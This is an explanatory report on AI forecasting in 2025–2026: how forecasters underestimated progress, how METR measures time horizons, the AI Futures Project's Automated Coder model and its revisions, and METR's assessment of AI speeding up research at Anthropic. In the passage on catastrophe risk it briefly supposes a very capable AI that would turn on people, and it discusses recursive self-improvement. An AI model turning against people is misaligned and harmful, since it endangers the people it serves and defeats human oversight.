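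| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most panellists: 4% | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment by late 2026 | Most forecasters: no large effect | No large effect |

Forecasters did worst on mathematics. The researchers whose median forecast was about 2054 had in mind problems like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions of which mathematicians had solved only one. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most about AI, had given this a 7% chance by December 2027. LEAP's median expert had given a 60% chance by 2040, even though that question also counted solutions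 in which AI only helped a great deal.

AI researchers seem to have misjudged which kinds of work would be hard for AI. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, they expected AI to take 17 years to become able to wire a new house and 22 to become able to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of open mathematics problems by October 2026.

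In the tournament described above, superforecasters in 2022 gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. The institute also found that both groups had underestimated how quickly AI would improve on three older tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

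The coding result is less impressive than it looks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed in December 2025. But a reader commented under the post that this meant solving five of fifteen problems, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. On such a small test, solving a couple more problems can raise the score by as much as forecasters expected over several years.

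The time-horizon forecasts were less wrong than Todd's comparison suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute collected them between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and told panellists that the current record was an hour and a half. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert had forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, so most of them had the number about right but expected it to take until December. Their error was partly due to the outdated record they were shown. Forecasters who start from the latest published score may already be months behind the models that companies have built.

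Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the new pace would last, so his forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores grow. If a score keeps doubling, going from 2% to 4% is as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first jump and expects two more points each time will predict 12% after five rounds, when doubling would give 64%. Doubling has to stop before 100%, but in the middle of the range a small error in timing produces a large error in the score. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was 62 points too low, but he had expected 97% by 2030, so his timing was a little over three years too late.

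The claim in his title that "almost everyone" underestimated AI is too strong. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey in which 421 people, between November 2024 and January 2025, forecast how AI would progress over the year ahead. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their combined forecast was about right on test scores, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. These respondents probably followed AI more closely than most people do and only had to look about a year ahead, but their forecasts show that it was possible to get 2025 roughly right.

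### Predictions that came too early

Some of the most famous predictions about AI have failed in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of them and has settled five. Only one of those five came true, the prediction of an olympiad gold medal. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so one in five is a poor estimate of how often people in AI are right.

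Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now", saying it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. But the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is still a shortage. This growth refutes the conclusion Hinton drew about jobs but not his claim about what machines would be able to do, since a forecaster can be roughly right about how well software reads scans and still be quite wrong about how hospitals will use it.

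The other three forecasts had deadlines in 2025. Elon Musk said in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90% of code. The site marks all three as missed. Another of Amodei's forecasts has a year left before its deadline. He told an audience at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, as Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported.

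Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. His rule is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen months. This fits Amodei's claim about code fairly well, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. It fits Hinton's five-year forecast, which ended in 2021, much less well. The rule can't be tested on Musk's forecast because there is no agreed test for being smarter than any human.

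People inside AI companies still expect far more of AI than the public does. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their present work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The staff may know more about AI. They also already get more out of it, with 59% saying it cuts some tasks to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. They may be generalising from jobs that suit AI unusually well, such as writing software.

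### What the record supports

People forecasting AI test scores now have reason to expect faster progress than the typical expert did in 2025. This applies only partly to the economy. Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of it would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and most forecasters agreed. They were right about GDP and employment, though badly wrong about mathematics. The clearest exception is AI revenue, which most forecasters underestimated, although Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

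Some effects may not show up in the national totals. New graduates and others with up to a year's experience made up 15% of hires at the top fifteen technology companies in 2019 and 2023, and about 7% by late 2025. LEAP's median expert expects the share to stay near 7% until 2040. Some panellists blamed AI for the low share and others blamed the wider economy, so even a correct forecast would not establish how AI is affecting jobs.

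A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is harder to score. In March 2025 the association reported that 76% of 475 respondents, most of them AI researchers, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. They gave no date and no definition of "current", so nobody can yet say that they were wrong. People sometimes quote the result as evidence that progress was about to stall. If the respondents meant that, their forecast looks wrong now, because the four sources of progress that Todd had named (training on more text, training by trial and reward, giving models longer to think, and building them into agents) have all kept working. But someone could have foreseen all of those gains and still think that AGI needs a new idea.

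The record also covers only eighteen months, and its missed forecasts are not independent. Results on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon and the Millennium problem all came earlier than forecast, largely because AI progress sped up after 2024 and has not slowed. As evidence about forecasters' judgment, these misses are therefore closer to one mistake than to four. If progress slowed next year, the same people could overestimate it on every test at once.

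Changes in forecasts over a longer period give a somewhat better reason to suspect that the experts' dates are too late. Between AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys, the date by which experts gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task moved only from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey it was 2047. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that every group of forecasters it reviewed had brought its dates forward in recent years, and that none of them seemed especially reliable. Forecasters who can predict that they will soon revise their dates in one direction should make the revision now. Some of LEAP's members have begun to. On a ten-point scale of technological importance, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, superforecasters raised their average expectation for AI in 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Experts moved from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public hardly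 moved. All three groups answered before the mathematics results of autumn 2026.

These results are only weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Faster progress matters a good deal because it leaves less time for safeguards that take long to prepare. But mathematics tests don't measure what determines the chance that a very capable AI would turn on people or help one company dominate the rest. Forecasts of those outcomes have no track record, and the best available substitute is to check whether people who forecast short-range questions well hold different long-range views from other forecasters. Murphy and colleagues plan to do this with LEAP, which they intend to run until at least mid-2028. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI will probably be able to replace an AI company's whole research staff before then.

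## A forecasting model that gives its three authors different dates

Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead share a forecasting model at the AI Futures Project. In August 2026 they used it to forecast the same event, and their median dates ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. Lifland left a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. Forecasting is hard partly because the best-known measure of what AI can already do, METR's time horizon, is becoming less reliable as the models improve.

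### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins by paying people to do the tasks, most of which are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. These people are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of those who finish it, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

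success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is four hours and k is 1. The AI then succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is one hour.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the AI works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's testers start each task without prior context, like a new hire, so an experienced employee might need much less time for the same work.

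### Why the measure is weakening

METR measures a model's horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. This requires tasks that the model fails, and METR has been running short of them. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. But it had measured human times for only five of those 31. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released soon afterwards, solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that David Rein of METR warned readers to take the words "extremely noisy" literally.

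In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If horizons double every four months, going from the low end of that interval to the high end would take almost eleven months.

Noisy measurements can still show that a forecast was too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls her January prediction that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, she thought this was much too conservative, even though she didn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally.

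METR could add longer tasks, but that gets harder each time. According to a reply under the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, the existing human completion times took several researcher-years to collect and are still incomplete. Most tasks that take a person more than 16 hours also depend on things outside the task, so self-contained test tasks represent them poorly.

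The choice of statistics also matters more. In March, METR (2026) described a modelling mistake. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is fairly good news for forecasters, because a wrong starting point distorts a forecast less than a wrong growth rate does.

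Even the growth rate needs careful interpretation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line that spans both ranges counts easy and hard doublings equally.

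On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest update, which uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes the results as mixed. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

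These failures matter for forecasts because companies train AI most easily on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. An AI that replaced a company's programmers or researchers would also have to decide what is worth building, and a horizon based on checkable tasks is weak evidence of whether it could.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with OpenAI's and Google's reports of real work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if both kinds of horizon doubled every four months, horizons on real work would trail those on METR's test by about 20 months. Naam also finds that the gap is growing. This is more serious than a constant lag, which would only delay the forecasts, because it means that their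 growth rate is wrong. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, however, since METR did not measure those horizons directly.

### From a measurement to a date

The AI Futures Model forecasts when the leading AI company will have an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The authors first set how much effective compute such an AI needs. Effective compute is the computing power that goes into training, adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it, so a better algorithm counts as extra chips. The model then simulates how fast effective compute will grow as companies buy chips, hire researchers and hand more of the research to AI.

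The authors originally set the threshold by extending METR's trend until it reached the horizon they thought an Automated Coder would need. Nobody knows what that horizon is, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. In April, Kokotajlo cut his own requirement from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With the horizon doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

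The authors also had to decide whether each doubling would come faster than the last. A METR researcher calculated in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that this assumption alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The authors' model has 33 parameters, and the researcher's has eight. The researcher recommends rough estimates of uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up work, to get a much narrower range.

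In August the AI Futures Project added uplift and revenue as alternative ways of setting the threshold. The leading AI developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability that is now rising by about 15 points a year. The authors guess how much that company will be earning when it gets an Automated Coder, then project when its revenue will reach that level, assuming growth of fivefold to sevenfold a year instead of the recent tenfold. If the required revenue were ten times today's, the company would reach it in 14 months at sevenfold growth and 17 months at fivefold. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

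The authors give uplift the most weight. They think it is clearer how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than what its time horizon would be, and they expect uplift to grow more steadily. The great weakness of uplift is that it is hard to measure.

### The uplift calculation

Coding uplift is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1x means that AI doesn't help, so the authors track uplift minus one, which is what AI adds. A simplified version of their model has three inputs, and Kokotajlo's median estimates for them in August were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder.

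Going from 2x to 20x takes uplift minus one from 1 to 19. This requires log₂(19) doublings, or about 4.25. At five months each they take 21 months, so starting in August 2026 gives an Automated Coder in May 2028. Other inputs give quite different dates:

| Doubling time | Starting from 2x | Starting from 1.2x |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | November 2027 (15 months) | July 2028 (23 months) |
| 5 months | May 2028 (21 months) | May 2029 (33 months) |
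| 8 months | June 2029 (34 months) | January 2031 (53 months) |

The low starting point comes from METR's troubled attempt to repeat its trial with programmers, which gave an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought this figure was too low because of the programmers who dropped out. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4x on average. With a starting point of 4x and a doubling time of five months, the model's date for the Automated Coder is September 2027.

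The evidence for the doubling time is shakier. Anthropic's staff surveys gave an uplift of 1.25x for a model from September 2025 and 4x for one seven months later. Uplift minus one rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later model, Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then raised it to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, who both thought growth was slower.

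They argue that staff who exaggerate would probably do so in both surveys, leaving the growth rate about right. But the earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one is a geometric mean. And when uplift is close to 1x, a small error changes the growth rate a lot. If the true uplift in September 2025 had been 1.5x, there would have been 2.6 doublings instead of 3.6.

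The threshold matters less. In the full model, an Automated Coder typically needs an uplift of 32x, which would add only three and a half months to the simple calculation. This low sensitivity to the threshold is an advantage of forecasting with uplift instead of time horizons.

A reader raised a harder problem in a comment under the August post. A large speed-up doesn't prove that AI can work without people. Suppose AI does 95% of a programming job instantly and a person has to do the other 5%. The work goes 20 times faster, which is Kokotajlo's threshold, but the company still needs its programmers to finish it. The full model partly deals with this by requiring AI to be able to do the whole range of coding tasks. But the authors still have to assume how hard the last few tasks will be, and past uplift is weak evidence about that.

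### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project also estimates the date in a way that hardly uses the model. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has AI taking over coding by the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication. The project now compares the pace of real events with the scenario and lengthens the scenario's timeline to match. If events move at 75% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months become 28 and the Automated Coder arrives in August 2027. At 60%, they become 35 and it arrives in March 2028.

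In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress was at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. The estimate depends heavily on how they average the predictions. In February, averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, but treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

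Some of the forecasts were very good. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario put Chinese developers about six months behind in mid-2026, and the authors now estimate seven. But they expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. They also expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which it apparently hasn't done. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as the authors' model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as their published curve, because that curve contained an error. Readers in 2025 had only the published curve to use, so 0.66 seems the fairer grade.

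The forecast did worst on uplift, the speed-up of AI research. A piece in the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that, on the authors' own estimate, uplift was only 17% of what they had predicted, and that the 65% grade mostly reflected things like test scores and data centre construction. One of the graders replied that the AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the revenue in the scenario. That is evidence that people find AI useful, but it doesn't make up for the error in the uplift forecast, and the authors now trust uplift more than any other measure for predicting an Automated Coder.

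*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check, was more favorable. It found that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. The scenario was published in April 2025, so about five months of predicted progress took about six months, which is 83% of the predicted pace. These were the easiest predictions to verify.

### Three forecasts from one model

In August the authors adjusted the model's results by their own judgement and gave these dates for the Automated Coder, in the update by Lifland and colleagues:

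| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

The early dates are within five months of one another, while the late ones are 40 years apart. The forecasters largely agree about how soon an Automated Coder could arrive but disagree about how long it could take if current trends don't continue.

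Kokotajlo trusts the model most. Time horizons, revenue, uplift and the grading of *AI 2027* had all given him nearly the same date, so he made his forecast slightly more confident than the model's and moved it one month earlier. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because horizons, revenue and uplift all feed into the same simulation of AI progress, and the same person chose the inputs. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

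Lifland set his forecast later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. He had done the same with the model behind *AI 2027*, which gave December 2028 for a similar milestone when his own median was 2030. In August he still thought the later date looked more accurate. He also suspects that a shortage of good training data could slow progress, especially where AI-written data is a poor substitute.

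The model gave Halstead a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures were overconfident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. He also had reasons to expect an earlier date. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 already matched expert humans at "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, at least on tasks with checkable answers. But he thought that poor reasoning or imperfect alignment might hold AI back even if its technical skills kept improving.

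All three forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as they technically can. Until August, the published notes on the forecasts implied that they allowed for slowdowns, such as government intervention, although some of the authors were already assuming there would be none.

### Four revisions in a year

When the AI Futures Project launched the model in December 2025, its dates for full coding automation were three to five years later than those from the *AI 2027* model. An important reason was that the authors had come to expect AI to help less with research before it could fully automate coding. In January, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

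By April, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave faster growth in time horizons as one of the main reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had changed his to 4.5 months. In August, with uplift and revenue in the model, their medians moved again, to November 2027 and January 2030.

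Lifland and colleagues made their largest revision on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. They were reacting to the 1.7x speed-up they had inferred from the assessment, which even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a probability of under 4%. All the forecasters now thought that a superhuman AI researcher, their name for an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff, would probably arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder, a less demanding milestone, had been 2030.

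They kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026, and half of these had a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. That date deserves little weight on its own, because it comes from a few simulations that they had considered unlikely, and because METR would not have been surprised by a much smaller speed-up. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May, the predicted date was later. Their simpler extrapolations, which don't depend on those few simulations, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

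The new figure also reversed their view of *AI 2027*. In February, its forecast of how much AI would contribute to research had looked far too high. By November, Lifland and colleagues had calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. If METR is right, the authors' mistake in December 2025 was abandoning a roughly correct assumption. They looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no strong conclusions.

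Frequent revision isn't a fault in itself. A forecaster who kept the same date through 2026 would have ignored a lot of evidence, and these authors explained each time what had changed their minds. Their dates moved earlier three times in a row, but that is weak evidence of bias, since three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. Before that, in December, the dates had moved later.

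The size of the revisions is more worrying. Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone moved by about two years between January and August, partly because of judgement calls such as his lower horizon requirement. The authors didn't settle their assumptions about slowdowns until August, and in November they emphasised a different milestone, which makes their forecasts harder to score later. They have been responsive, but their medians have been too unstable for anyone to plan around.

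The early end of the range has been more useful for planning. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2027. A government that prepared for that possibility in January would have had little to change in November. One that prepared for an Automated Coder in late 2029 would have found in August that it had two years less than it thought.

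## How fast AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic

The forecasts with the earliest dates depend on AI taking over more and more of the work of improving AI. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which led Lifland and colleagues in November to forecast earlier dates, is the best public evidence that this has begun. It is good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before, but weaker evidence that the process will keep accelerating.

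### The feedback loop

Recursive self-improvement starts when a company uses its AI models to do research on AI, such as writing code, running experiments and looking for better training methods. When that research produces a better model, the company uses it to do the same research faster, so the next model arrives sooner. An "intelligence explosion" is the extreme version, in which this loop takes AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months.

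Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each later one takes more work. AI can keep accelerating its own development only if it gets better at research faster than the research gets harder.

In the simplest case, AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good does it twice as fast. The pace of progress then depends on r, the number of times the software doubles in quality whenever the total research effort so far doubles. If r is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research as the last, but the AI also works twice as fast, so it takes the same time. If r is above 1, the next doubling needs less than twice as much research, so it takes less time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and progress slows towards the pace that new chips and new staff can sustain.

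Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. If the first takes six months, the rest go like this:

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 1.1 | 5.6 months | 3.4 months | 3.8 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.9 | 6.5 months | 12 months | 7.2 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 28.5 months | 12.3 years |

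Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. The second doubling takes less than a month longer with r at 0.9 than at 1.1, so the two would be hard to tell apart from early data, but the tenth doubling is more than three times as fast at 1.1. At 1.1, the formula gives infinitely good software after about eight years, so r would have to fall at some point.

A shortage of computing power could keep progress from accelerating even if r is above 1. Researchers test ideas by training models, and better software doesn't by itself give them more chips. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time. Cotra uses a simple model in which researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally. Doubling the work with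 the same chips then multiplies research effort by only about 1.41, the square root of two. In that model, progress accelerates only if r is above 2, and at an r of 1.25 each doubling would take 23% longer than the last.

Slow experiments have a similar effect. Suppose a project needs 10 days of work at a desk and 20 days of waiting for a model to train. If AI makes the desk work 10 times faster, the project takes 21 days instead of 30, which is only 1.4 times as fast. Even if the desk work took no time, the project would still take 20 days. Researchers could partly offset this by choosing experiments better or running smaller ones, and better software can reduce the computing power each experiment needs. AI companies have most of the evidence on how much these changes can help.

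### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

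In the assessment, which METR published on 5 November, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer program or a language model can grade. METR said 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have been surprising either.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval is too narrow because it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choices METR made in the analysis. Other reasonable choices, such as how task difficulty is distributed, give estimates from 1.1, which would hardly be worth investigating, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these choices fit the data about equally well.

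When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the 1.9x exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would be a reason to trust the Anthropic-only estimate. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which makes any later pace look faster.

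The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace, but the newer internal models don't fit that pattern. The result also doesn't seem to come from METR's expectations, since Mowshowitz says its team had not expected substantial acceleration. He adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

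Bottlenecks matter most for the feedback loop. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's finding that neither computing power nor data seemed to be holding Anthropic back. That would be strong evidence against the simple model in which a fixed supply of chips stops the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the details. It also redacted important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast its algorithms were improving, and forecasts for future models. In total, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

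Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, publicly gave much the same reason and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The reason is plausible, because a description of what is speeding up Anthropic's research could help its competitors speed up too, which would make the problem worse. But readers now have to trust METR, which has noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. METR was open about its conflicts of interest, including a job offer from Anthropic that one team member had declined. It is also hard to guess whether Anthropic would want the speedup to look large or small. Fast progress would appeal to investors just before the company sold shares to the public, but its chief executive was calling for the industry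 to slow down.

### How much of it is due to AI

A company can speed up for ordinary reasons, such as buying more chips or hiring more people. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the overall pace has doubled, 80% of the increase would be a 1.8x speed-up from AI alone. Taking 80% on a logarithmic scale instead gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74x, close to the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues inferred.

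Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI was speeding up their research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

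A 12x speedup for individuals could still be compatible with a 2x speedup for the company. Cotra starts from the 2x and works out how much faster researchers' work would have to be. Progress in AI comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each contributed half of the old pace, better methods would have to arrive three times as fast to double the total, because compute is still growing at its old rate. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and experiments, and if the two matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of that range, or four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about 10x, because researchers who go faster also use up the easy ideas faster.

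The match between her 10x and the staff's 12x is less impressive than it looks, because her answer depends heavily on how much experiments matter. If researchers' work counted for two thirds of the process instead of half, they would need to work only about five times as fast to produce a threefold increase in better methods. Her last step also implies, uncomfortably for Anthropic, that AI has to keep getting better at research and help more and more just to hold progress at twice the old pace, since the company's human workforce is growing at roughly the old rate.

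AI still mostly assists with research rather than doing it alone. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers had seen "signs of life". In September, Anthropic began publishing how much of its AI research AI performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the first figure. Extrapolating Anthropic's data, Todd expects Claude to lead its research by mid-2027 and thinks near-full automation by the end of that year is plausible. A straight extrapolation could easily give dates that are too early, because the last part of the work may be much harder to hand over to AI than the first 26 percent.

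In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests a different explanation, which is that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast, in mid-to-late 2024. Epoch AI had linked that acceleration to the first reasoning models, which companies train with trial and reward to work through a problem before answering. Nobody attributed it to AI doing the research, because the AI agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025. If Anthropic had added a new speed-up on top of OpenAI's, the leading edge of AI would have sped up twice, and it has not.

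On the public data alone, this explanation is about as good as METR's. The two partly overlap, since METR also thought that something other than AI had a lot to do with the start of the acceleration. They differ on what is driving it now, and METR's reasons are redacted. The next year should help to settle this, because a one-off improvement in training would leave Anthropic on a steeper but straight line, whereas a strong feedback loop would make the line keep getting steeper.

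### Pretraining loss and a test of invention

OpenAI has published a different kind of measurement. Companies train a model to predict text before they train it to be useful, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. A related measure, perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step, so a perplexity of 2 is like guessing a coin toss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's results for 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling by about 2% a year to falling by about 14% a year.

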